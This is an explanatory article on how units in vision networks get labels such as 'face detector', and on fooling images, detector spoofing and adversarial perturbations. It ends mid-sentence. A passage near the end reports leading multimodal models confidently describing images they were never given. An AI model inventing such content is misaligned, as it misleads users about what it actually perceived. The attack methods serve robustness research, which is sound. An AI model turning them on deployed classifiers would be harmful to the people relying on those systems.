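# Fooling images, adversarial examples and functional labels such as "face detector" in vision networks

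## What it means to call a unit a face detector

A vision network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of an image and returns numbers, usually as a guess at what the image shows. Researchers describe small parts of these programs by what they seem to detect, using functional labels such as "face detector", "wheel detector" or "Labrador unit". Physiologists have described brain cells and areas the same way for much longer. These labels are convenient, but it is not obvious how much they imply. This uncertainty matters in practice when a part misfires, meaning that it responds strongly to an image that lacks the thing in its label.

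*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that displays the activity inside a trained network while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. One unit, conv5_2, responded most strongly to dog faces, and the nine training images that activated it most supported this. Yet it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. The paper calls another unit, conv5_151, a face detector. The nine images that activated it most were human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face and a lion's. The label "face detector" may only need to be read as including animal faces. But because conv5_2 responds to flowers, "dog-face detector" is either false of it or true only in a looser sense that allows for that response.

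### Units, activations and class outputs

Most of the networks at issue are convolutional classifiers. A typical example is AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its layout. The first layer has 96 filters, each an 11-by-11 grid of weights that moves across the image four pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones, and pooling steps in between keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. After five such layers come three "fully connected" layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The last has 1,000 units, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled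 photographs. Training adjusts the weights until the unit for the correct category tends to have the highest output.

A unit is one artificial neuron or one filter, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The last step turns negative sums into zero, so it leaves this one unchanged, and 0.666 is the unit's entire response. Labels such as "face" or "flower" are an observer's interpretation of how this number changes from image to image.

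A filter yields a map of numbers, one for each position in the image, and researchers usually take the map's peak or average as the filter's activation. The fifth layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, each with a 13 by 13 map. Most papers count each filter as one unit, for a total of 256, but *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) counts each position separately, for a total of 43,264. Counts of "face units" from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

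The 1,000 units of the last layer are class outputs. A final step called softmax turns their activations into probabilities. The probability of class *i* is exp(*a*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*a*ⱼ) over all classes *j*, and this probability is the network's confidence. The probabilities must add up to one, even for an image that shows none of the 1,000 categories. When Yosinski and colleagues showed the network webcam video of a person in an ordinary room, no class received a high probability, as one would hope, but the probabilities varied widely with camera noise alone.

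A class output has its label by construction, since training raised its activation for images that people had tagged "rose". But Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, explains a "rose unit" as one that responds more strongly, though not exclusively, to visual shapes common in ImageNet's pictures of roses. A hidden unit, in any layer before the last, is not trained to match a label, so its label is a hypothesis formed afterwards. ImageNet has no face category, for example, and Yosinski and colleagues suppose that conv5_151, the hidden unit labelled a face detector, arose because faces are useful partial information for other decisions. A label for a whole network ("this program recognises Labradors") concerns the final answer. A hidden unit can misfire without changing that answer, because many other units contribute to it, and the answer can be wrong even when no single hidden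 unit has behaved unusually. Evidence against a label at one level therefore needs further argument before it counts against a label at another.

### How a unit gets its label

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), most labels are meant to approximate, in words, the function from images to a unit's activations. A reader should be able to tell from the label which images activate the unit strongly and which do not. Labelling methods have always been better at describing the first group than the second.

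The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. MIT CSAIL's *Peering into neural networks* describes an early version, in which researchers took each unit's top ten images and paid online workers to state what they had in common. Gale and colleagues report a stricter variant by Zhou and colleagues, who took the top 60 images and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of them showed the same thing. But as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) remark in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, if the top image shows a bird on a branch, nobody can tell whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The top images also don't show what ranks just below them. For example, the top nine for conv5_2 included no flowers.

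With annotated image sets, researchers can label units by measurement instead of by guessing. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeds at only 1% of image positions, and mark the regions above it. They compare these with the regions in which a separate program finds a given concept. The score, intersection over union, is the area that lies in both regions divided by the area that lies in either. The unit is named after the best-scoring of 1,825 concepts, and it counts as a detector if the score reaches 4%. Unit 150, in a network trained only to sort photographs into kinds of scene, became an "airplane" unit with a modest score of 9.0%. Such a label means that no other concept on the list fitted better, so the fit can still be rather poor. However, a simple cut-off on unit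 150's activation told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

Other researchers borrow their test images from brain imaging. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, showed a network the same faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects that are used to locate the matching brain areas in people. One of their rules counts a unit as face-selective if its mean response to faces is at least twice its mean response to each other category. The result therefore depends on which other categories are tested. Kreiman trained a toy network on six classes, none of them faces or houses, and then showed it faces and houses. The "sports car" output averaged 4.59 for sports cars, 0.47 for faces and −1.54 for houses. An experimenter who tested only faces and houses might well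 have labelled it a "face unit".

The third approach generates new images instead of using existing ones. Starting from random pixels *x*, the program calculates how the unit's activation *a* would change with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats: *x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *η* is the size of the step. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Without further constraints, this tends to produce something like coloured static. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty *R*(*x*) for unnatural images and maximise *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) instead. Nguyen and colleagues say openly that the purpose is to keep the search among images that people can interpret. A recognisable face at the end therefore shows that face-like images activate the unit strongly, but not that only they do, because the penalty has steered the search away from most other images.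 Even for a class output, the resulting image may not clearly depict the class. Kreiman made an image of smeared, vaguely canine patches that activated AlexNet's Labrador output more strongly than any of 1,846 photographs of Labradors.

The newest systems automate the guessing of labels. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. The language model then tries to propose a better concept, usually for ten rounds. In one run the label moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The label need not come from a fixed list, but the score measures only how strongly a concept activates the unit, not how many other things also activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the usual quality scores can easily miss this problem. They made correct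 labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether the scores fell. Only five of 18 scores passed. LINE reports gains on two of the scores that failed, though it also does best overall on correlation, which passed.

Such labels follow a practice in neurology and physiology, where a part of the brain could be named for what excites it or for what a patient loses when it is damaged. Nguyen and colleagues trace naming by what excites a cell to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired in response to edges at a certain angle and so became known as an "edge detector". The discovery of face cells was partly luck. By Kreiman's account, Gross and Desimone saw neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex fire when one of the investigators walked past. The fusiform face area in humans was named for its stronger response to faces. Kanwisher and coworkers found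 it more active when people viewed faces than when they viewed assorted common objects, according to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*. Naming by what a patient loses is older. Paul Broca announced in 1861 that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and the function of the region that bears his name has been disputed ever since, as Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) recall in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. The equivalent loss for faces is prosopagnosia, which *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* defines as a failure to recognise familiar faces without any wider failure of vision or memory. It most often follows damage to the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes. Researchers have recently begun to apply methods for labelling network units to the brain.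 *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses computer models of recorded cells to produce machine-written descriptions of neurons in two visual areas of the monkey, V1 and V4. Images generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

One can measure how well a label fits by picking a threshold and counting any activation above it as a response. The hit rate is the share of images with a face that trigger a response, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a face that do. Precision is the share of the unit's responses that are to images with a face.

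Take 10,000 images, of which 5% contain a face, and a unit with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Face | No face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit responds | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Unit does not respond | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The precision is 400/875, or about 46%. More than half of this "face detector's" responses are to images without faces, although it ignores 95% of such images. In general, if *p* is the share of images with faces, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same unit would have a precision of 94% on a test set that is half faces. Laboratory sets are often balanced in this way, unlike the images found in the world.

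Raising the activation threshold usually increases a unit's precision but lowers its hit rate. A unit whose strongest responses are nearly all to one category may still miss most of that category, as Gale and colleagues found with butterflies.

A label that is too broad leaves different traces in these figures from one that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Call it a "dog" unit, and its hit rate is perfect but its precision is two thirds, because of the cat. Call it an "animal" unit, and the precision is perfect but the hit rate is a half. Only "pet" gets full marks on both. (They attach the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round, because they score the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Gale and colleagues, for their part, sometimes give as a false-alarm rate the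 share of responses that are wrong, which is one minus precision.)

### Three readings of a label

On the strict reading, a face detector responds to all faces and only to faces, so one clear response to a non-face, or one clear failure to respond to a face, is enough to show that the label is wrong. A unit that meets this standard is traditionally called a grandmother cell, after the imaginary neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Such units do exist for some things. Gale and colleagues cite a unit for the letter "j" that Bowers and colleagues found in small networks trained to hold several words in memory. Every item with the letter activated the unit more than any item without it.

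On the statistical reading, a face detector only has to respond mostly to faces among ordinary images. Unit 150 is a candidate for "airplane" in this sense. One strange image doesn't refute the label, and an image that nobody would meet outside a laboratory may not even belong to the population in question. Low precision or a low hit rate over a fair sample would count against the label. Someone must also decide how low is too low, which Gale and colleagues grant is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider is that, at some threshold, hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms. At the threshold in the table, the unit has 400 hits, which is more than its 100 misses but fewer than its 475 false alarms.

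On the functional reading, the unit's role is to signal faces, and later parts of the network use its activation as a sign that a face is present. The best worked-out example is the curve detectors in a network called InceptionV1, for which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offered seven kinds of evidence in *Zoom In*. Some of it is the kind already described, such as top images and synthesised ones. They also worked out from the incoming weights how these units find curves, wrote a substitute by hand that behaved much like the original, and checked that the later units that use their output respond to circles, spirals and similar shapes. They concede that something else might, in rare cases, also make the units fire. A functional label can still hold in that case. It becomes doubtful if later units don't use the signal or use it for something else, or if removing the unit doesn't change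 how the network handles faces. It is also doubtful if the unit seems to have several roles, like the one in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A unit can be a face detector in the statistical sense without being one in the functional sense. Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and, without training it, found about 250 units in the fifth layer, by their method of counting, that responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. The researchers could use these responses to detect faces, but no later part of the network had been trained to do so.

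For conv5_2, the flowers on the blanket rule out the strict reading. Testing the statistical reading would require a count over many ordinary images, and testing the functional one would require knowing what the layers above do with the unit's output.

The flowers turned up by accident, but most of the evidence on misfires comes from images made deliberately. A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise as any object but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. One example from Nguyen and colleagues looks like static, but a close copy of AlexNet classifies it as a bell pepper. An adversarial image is an existing image with a small change, called an adversarial perturbation, computed to alter a network's response. Researchers usually measure the perturbation's size by epsilon, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255.

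## Unrecognisable images that classifiers label with confidence

Most later work on fooling images goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), which used an automated search to make new images for every class of a trained network. The researchers hoped that people would recognise the images, but most were abstract patterns or static, which the network classified as starfish, baseballs or remote controls with more than 99% confidence.

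They ran the search on two networks. One was a close copy of AlexNet. Its top choice was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, close to the best error rate of the time. The other was LeNet, a much smaller network that sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into the classes 0 to 9 and gets 0.94% of them wrong.

### How the images are made

The search uses a program called MAP-Elites, which imitates natural selection. The program keeps an archive of the image that has so far received the network's highest confidence for each class. It repeatedly picks an archived image at random, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the changed image gets a higher confidence for any class than the archived image for that class, it replaces that image. A descendant of a lizard image can thus become the archived image for "quilt". MAP-Elites uses only the network's confidences,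 so it needs no access to the weights and doesn't reward images for looking like anything to a person.

The effect of a random change depends on how the program stores an image. The direct encoding, or pixel encoding, stores three colour values for each pixel of a 256 by 256 image, or one grey value for each pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image. Each value starts out random and initially has a 10% chance of changing at every step. This chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

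With the indirect encoding, or pattern encoding, the program stores a formula that takes a pixel's position (*x*, *y*) and returns its colour. The formula is a small network, called a "compositional pattern-producing network", built from functions such as sines and bell curves. For example, passing *x* through a bell curve makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and passing *y* through a sine makes bands repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can alter the whole image in a regular way. The formulas start simple, and evolution adds parts.

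This encoding can produce recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people had used it to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and had named the results. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these images through the ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name. So if the automated search found no recognisable starfish, the encoding was not the reason.

They also tried gradient ascent, the method of repeated small steps that researchers use to synthesise a unit's preferred image. Here they used it to increase the class's softmax probability. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the confidence reached 99.99%. Again, the images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty that pulled the pixels back towards the average at each step produced more recognisable features, but the network's confidence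 was nearly as high without them, averaging 98.6% with the penalty for the examples shown in *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

### Results on digits and photographs

On digits, every run with pixel encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce an image for each digit at 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding. None of the images looked like handwriting.

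Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST, with only 60,000 training images, was too small, and that a network trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet would be harder to fool. It was harder to fool with pixel-encoded images. The network's median confidence on them was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Pattern-encoded images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The same network's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A confidence threshold would therefore not separate the evolved patterns from real photographs.

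Many of the images also worked on networks other than the one used to evolve them. Two ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the pattern-encoded images. Agreement was much lower across architectures. AlexNet shared the top label for 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the images must rely on something that different networks share. But much of the effect is specific to one network. Even with identical architectures, only 6.1% of the images got at least 99% confidence for the same label from both networks, and where the labels agreed, the network used to evolve the image was nearly always more confident.

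Averaging several networks doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers evolved images to raise the mean confidence of three networks, and after 4,000 generations that mean exceeded 90% for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a digit classifier resist fooling images by putting those images in a new class and retraining the network. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added them to the extra class and retrained again, continuing through 15 iterations. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence with which the networks classified newly evolved images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network but was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

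On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only because the new class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. The retrained network also wrongly put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class. It had evidently learned the visual style of pattern-encoded images, which is easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes. That would explain why retraining failed on digits.

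### Why softmax gives high confidence

The softmax function partly explains this confidence. Its probabilities must add up to one across the classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If one class scores 12 and the other 999 score 0, the confidence is *e*¹² / (*e*¹² + 999), or 99.4%. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 0 for one class and −12 for all the others also gives 99.4%, even though the winning unit's activation is zero.

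High confidence in the label for a fooling image therefore shows that one class output exceeded the others by a wide margin, but not that this output was high compared with its values for other images. The smeared image that Kreiman made for AlexNet's Labrador output is better evidence of a misfire in the narrower sense, because it activated that output more than any photograph of a Labrador did.

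An image can also raise a class's score a lot and still get low confidence. Suppose an image raises ten similar classes to a score of 12 and leaves the other 990 at 0. Each of the ten then gets a confidence of only 10%. This may be why the search did poorly on dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has well over a hundred classes. An image with doglike features raises the scores of many breeds at once, and to fool the network it must raise one breed well above similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues offer this explanation and also suggest that the network is harder to fool about dogs and cats because it was trained on more images of them.

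### What a classifier learns

Another part of the explanation, and the one Nguyen and colleagues favour, is that these networks are discriminative models, which estimate *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a class *y* given an image *x*. A generative model estimates the joint probability *p*(*y*, *x*), from which one can also calculate *p*(*x*), the probability of encountering such an image.

Some invented numbers show the difference. An odd pattern might appear in one in 10¹² photographs of baseballs and one in 10¹⁸ photographs of any other class. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, the probability of "baseball" given this pattern is 1 / (1 + 999 × 10⁻⁶), or 99.9%. That probability is correct for comparing the classes, but it doesn't reflect that almost nobody would ever photograph such an image.

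Real networks are also not trained to classify such images correctly. Training sets the boundaries between classes where there are photographs, and those boundaries extend through the rest of the vast space of possible images. The region that a network labels "baseball" may be far larger than the part that contains pictures of baseballs. An image in that region that is far from any boundary will get high confidence, even if it is nowhere near a picture of a baseball.

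Nguyen and colleagues suggested that generative models might be harder to fool, since one could discount a confident label when *p*(*x*), the probability the model assigns to the image itself, is low. They could not test the idea because generative models in 2015 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites discouraging later findings that generative models can assign high probability to inputs quite unlike their training data.

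### Scaling an image up

Hein and colleagues also proved that the problem is inherent in a large family of networks, those built from ReLUs ("rectified linear units"). These are the usual units that turn negative sums into zero. The proof goes roughly as follows.

For any given image, some units are at zero and the rest are active. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score of each class *k* is a linear formula, *v*ₖ · *x* + *a*ₖ. There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.

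Multiplying every pixel value of *x* by a growing number *α* moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back, and after finitely many crossings the input stays in one region. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes *k* and *j* is *α*(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ), which grows linearly with *α*. For almost any starting image, one class's lead over all the others keeps growing and its softmax probability approaches 1, even though scaling the input adds no evidence for that class. In the earlier example, a lead of 6 over 999 other classes gives a confidence of 29%, and doubling the lead to 12 gives 99.4%.

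Pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore measured the smallest scaling factor *α* that gave 99.9% confidence on random noise. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then cut the scaled images back to the permitted range by setting every value above the maximum to the maximum. At least 98.7% of these images still got more than 95% confidence. Scaling uniform noise by 28 and cutting it back sets about 96% of its values to the maximum, so the house-number network was confidently classifying something close to a blank white square.

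They also tested noise without scaling or optimising it. They made this noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing values at random, then blurring the result. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence in its top class averaged 82.5% on this noise, against 94.9% on real test images. The digit network averaged 46.3% on the noise. Ordinary noise can therefore make some networks overconfident, though not all to the same degree. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the image that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 100% for every network.

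Their remedy was to add noise images to the training data and penalise the network for being confident about them. This alone cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on plain noise to 10%, an even split among ten classes, but a search near the noise still found images that it labelled with 98.5% confidence. When they instead penalised the nearby image that drew the highest confidence, that figure fell to 11.2%, and errors on real photographs did not increase. The theorem still held for the improved network, which reached 99.9% confidence once they scaled the noise up by a median factor of 45. Removing the problem altogether requires a change of architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate the others as an input moves far from the training data, and proves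 that arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes cannot then occur.

### Features of the class without the object

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many pattern-encoded images contain features of the class they are labelled as. The baseball image has red stitching on a white background, the starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. Images evolved for the digit 1 tend to have vertical bars. The search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the others, not assemble them into an object.

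Many of the images repeat a motif, which could be a product of the encoding alone. To test this, the researchers erased some of the copies by hand. The networks' confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers concluded that the networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects, because a network that had learned that structure should be less confident about an image with dozens of fox ears.

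The evidence for this reading is uneven. The removal test was informal, with no count of how many images behaved this way. It is also easier to see stitching in a pattern after being told the answer is "baseball", and the researchers themselves say that people would not have named the class unprompted. Separate experiments have tested whether people can pick the network's answer from a list. The reading also fits the pattern-encoded images much better than the static, in which people can rarely make out any feature.

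Where this explanation fits, "baseball" can remain a good label for the output as a statistical claim about photographs, despite the misfire. An output that responds to red stitching on white will be right about nearly every photograph that contains such stitching, since few things other than baseballs have it. The label is misleading only if one takes it to mean that the output depends on a ball being there.

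### Face detectors

The 2015 experiments do not show that networks detect faces in static, because ImageNet has no class for human faces and so there was no face output to fool. Nguyen and colleagues only imagined that somebody might one day deceive a security camera in this way. Evidence about faces has to come from face detectors, the programs that mark where the faces are in a picture. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, a face detector can output "no face here", and this is by far its most common result.

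In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) attacked the Viola-Jones detector, then the industry standard, which compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a series of tests. It returns only yes or no, so an attacker has no confidence score to improve step by step. They therefore started from a real face and tried to hide it from people while the detector still found it. Blending the face with a picture of granite did not work, because the detector lost the face once the granite made up more than 16% of the mixture, while the researchers could still see it until 58%. So they moved one random pixel at a time halfway towards the granite, and undid the change whenever the detector lost the face. The final images looked to them like granite, sand or a white surface, but the detector still marked a face. A modified search produced an image that the detector marked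 97% of the time even after a webcam had filmed it from a tablet screen.

Only McCoyd and Wagner themselves judged whether a face was visible, and in some of the images they could make out a grid where the face had been. Unlike evolved static, these images are also not meaningless, because each was made from a real face by removing everything not needed for detection. Too little of the face remains for a person to notice it.

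It is easier to measure how often face detectors make mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018), Natsume, Inoue and colleagues tested Viola-Jones and a convolutional network detector on photographs with and without faces, and on 1,313 pictures of objects in which people see a face. Seeing a face in an object, such as a power socket, is called pareidolia.

| Share of images in which the detector marked a face | Viola-Jones | Convolutional detector |
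|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| No face | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Face-like objects | 1.1% | 7.1% |

If 5% of all images contained a face, these rates would give a precision of about 85% for Viola-Jones and about 71% for the convolutional detector. On the statistical reading, the label "face detector" fits both well.

Natsume and colleagues then collected more than 100,000 false alarms and trained new classifiers to tell them from other objects, without including real faces in the training. These classifiers recognised over 99% of real faces. The researchers infer that false alarms resemble faces by the detector's measure, even if they look nothing like faces to a person. The inference is plausible, but the test was lenient. The counterexamples in training were image regions that the detector had not marked as faces, and the test used only real faces that the convolutional detector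 had found. A classifier could therefore do well by learning what makes a detector respond.

Detection rates for face-like objects have stayed low even with better detectors. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) gathered five thousand pictures of such objects and tested RetinaFace, one of the most accurate detectors available. They scored it by average precision, which reaches 100% only if a detector finds every marked face and ranks them all above its false alarms. Two versions of RetinaFace scored 7.9% and 2.8%. Further training on face-like objects raised these scores to 33.9% and 27.1%. Further training on animal faces, with no face-like objects included, raised the original scores to 16.7% and 15.4%, while further training on human faces raised them only to 9.8% and 3.6%. The researchers suggest that people may see faces in things partly because evolution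 tuned them to notice animals as well as one another.

A power socket contains no face, so a detector that ignores the socket is correct, and a person who sees a face in it is, strictly speaking, making the mistake. In this result, the software fits a strict reading of the label "face detector" better than human vision does.

Hamilton and colleagues also asked how complex a random image must be before people or detectors find a face in it. In the more realistic of their two models, a face needs four features, each in its own region: two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Features of each kind appear at random, with an average of *λ* per region. A region passes if it has exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability *λe*^(−*λ*), and none of the three wrong kinds, which has probability *e*^(−3*λ*). All four regions pass with probability *λ*⁴*e*^(−16*λ*). This is highest at *λ* = 1/4 and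 falls off on both sides, because plain images have too few features and busy ones have too many in the wrong places. Consistent with the model, people who counted faces in noise images in the experiments reported the most at a middle level of detail, and so did the detectors that had received further training.

### Newer classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2015 experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together. They gave the search more attempts and added a simpler method of their own. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number, keeps the change if the confidence rises, and repeats this 50,000 times.

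| Median confidence over 1,000 classes | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern encoding, 2,000 attempts per class | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pixel encoding, 8,000 attempts | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding, 50,000 attempts | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Black image with altered pixels, 50,000 attempts | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the original settings are close to those of 2015. With about six times as many attempts, however, pixel noise reached 99.9%, so the old median of 21.59% was low because the search stopped early, not because the network resisted noise. In the altered black images, fewer than 4% of pixels differ from black. Stitching or buttons are hard to find in them, which is evidence against any explanation based on visible features alone. The transformer, the newest of the three architectures, was the easiest to fool with pixel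 noise.

Retraining with an extra class helped little here, except for ResNet-50 with pixel noise, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas the 2015 experiment involved training a whole new network, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier success on ImageNet.

### Models that match images with words

Many current systems have no fixed list of classes. A good number of them build on CLIP, which gives a similarity score to any image and any caption, with about 0.3 counting as a good match. Fooling images exist for CLIP too, although its score involves no softmax. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a single image, made with gradient steps, that fitted the titles of ten famous paintings at the same time. It scored at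 least 0.54 for every title, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles and random noise scored no more than 0.18 for any of them. The lack of a "none of these" answer therefore cannot be the whole explanation for fooling images, because this meaningless image outscored the real paintings without any competition between classes.

The missing answer still matters when people use such models to choose between categories. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) had several models sort face-like objects that people had judged not to look human into human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. RetinaFace marked a face in only about 1% of the pictures. They then cut each picture into 64 tiles and shuffled them, or replaced it with a plain patch of its average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers when the prompt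 described the categories as kinds of face.

| | Face-like object | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 19% | 86% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM are small vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL look alike in the first column, but Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every blank patch. When Chen and colleagues simply asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time, and it gave the same description with no image at all. It never answered "human" for a blank patch when the prompt listed only the category names, without calling them kinds of face, so the wording of the question had produced the error.

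An "other" option worked for CLIP only if its caption described something an image can show. When the caption was "none of the above", CLIP assigned only 0.5% of the shuffled pictures to "other", because no picture resembles that phrase. It assigned 62% of the shuffled pictures and 98% of the plain patches to "other" when the captions described visible content, such as a texture or pattern.

Larger models have shown a related fault. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in evaluations, most did so in 90 to 100% of cases. Without images, four such models also kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on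 six standard tests of visual understanding, so even a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has used the picture. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess.

Some of this depends on the format of the question. In an example from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), models had to choose which of four things was visible in an image they had not been given. GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall, but the options did not include "there is no image". The format is a weaker explanation for the results of the missing-image tests by Asadi and colleagues, because a model could have replied that it had received no image.

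However, a missing image is different from a fooling image, and none of these experiments gave a leading model a picture evolved to deceive it. The 2015 result still holds for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and a longer search makes it stronger than it first appeared. The documented failures in vision-language models are of a different kind, in which the models use the words of the question to fill in what the image lacks.

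## Small perturbations and the features they use

Fooling images look strange to people, so a network's strange answers to them are perhaps not very surprising. An adversarial perturbation is more surprising because it completely changes the network's answer to a photograph that usually looks the same to people. Since only the perturbation is new, its content may reveal what the network responds to.

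### Computing a perturbation

The method comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, it looks for the smallest change *r* that makes the network classify *x* + *r* as *l* while keeping every pixel value within the permitted range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the researchers minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) instead. The loss, which training normally reduces by adjusting the weights, is low when the network favours *l*. The constant *c* sets how much the size of the change counts, and the researchers varied it to look for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

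This worked for every image tested. AlexNet classified a random selection of photographs as ostriches after pixel changes averaging about 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. Perturbations of about 6% of the pixel range reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

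Some perturbations also worked on other networks. Perturbations computed for a network with two layers of 200 units made a network with two layers of 100 units misclassify 20.3% of the images, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors. Perturbations computed for one network also caused errors in another trained on a separate half of the data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

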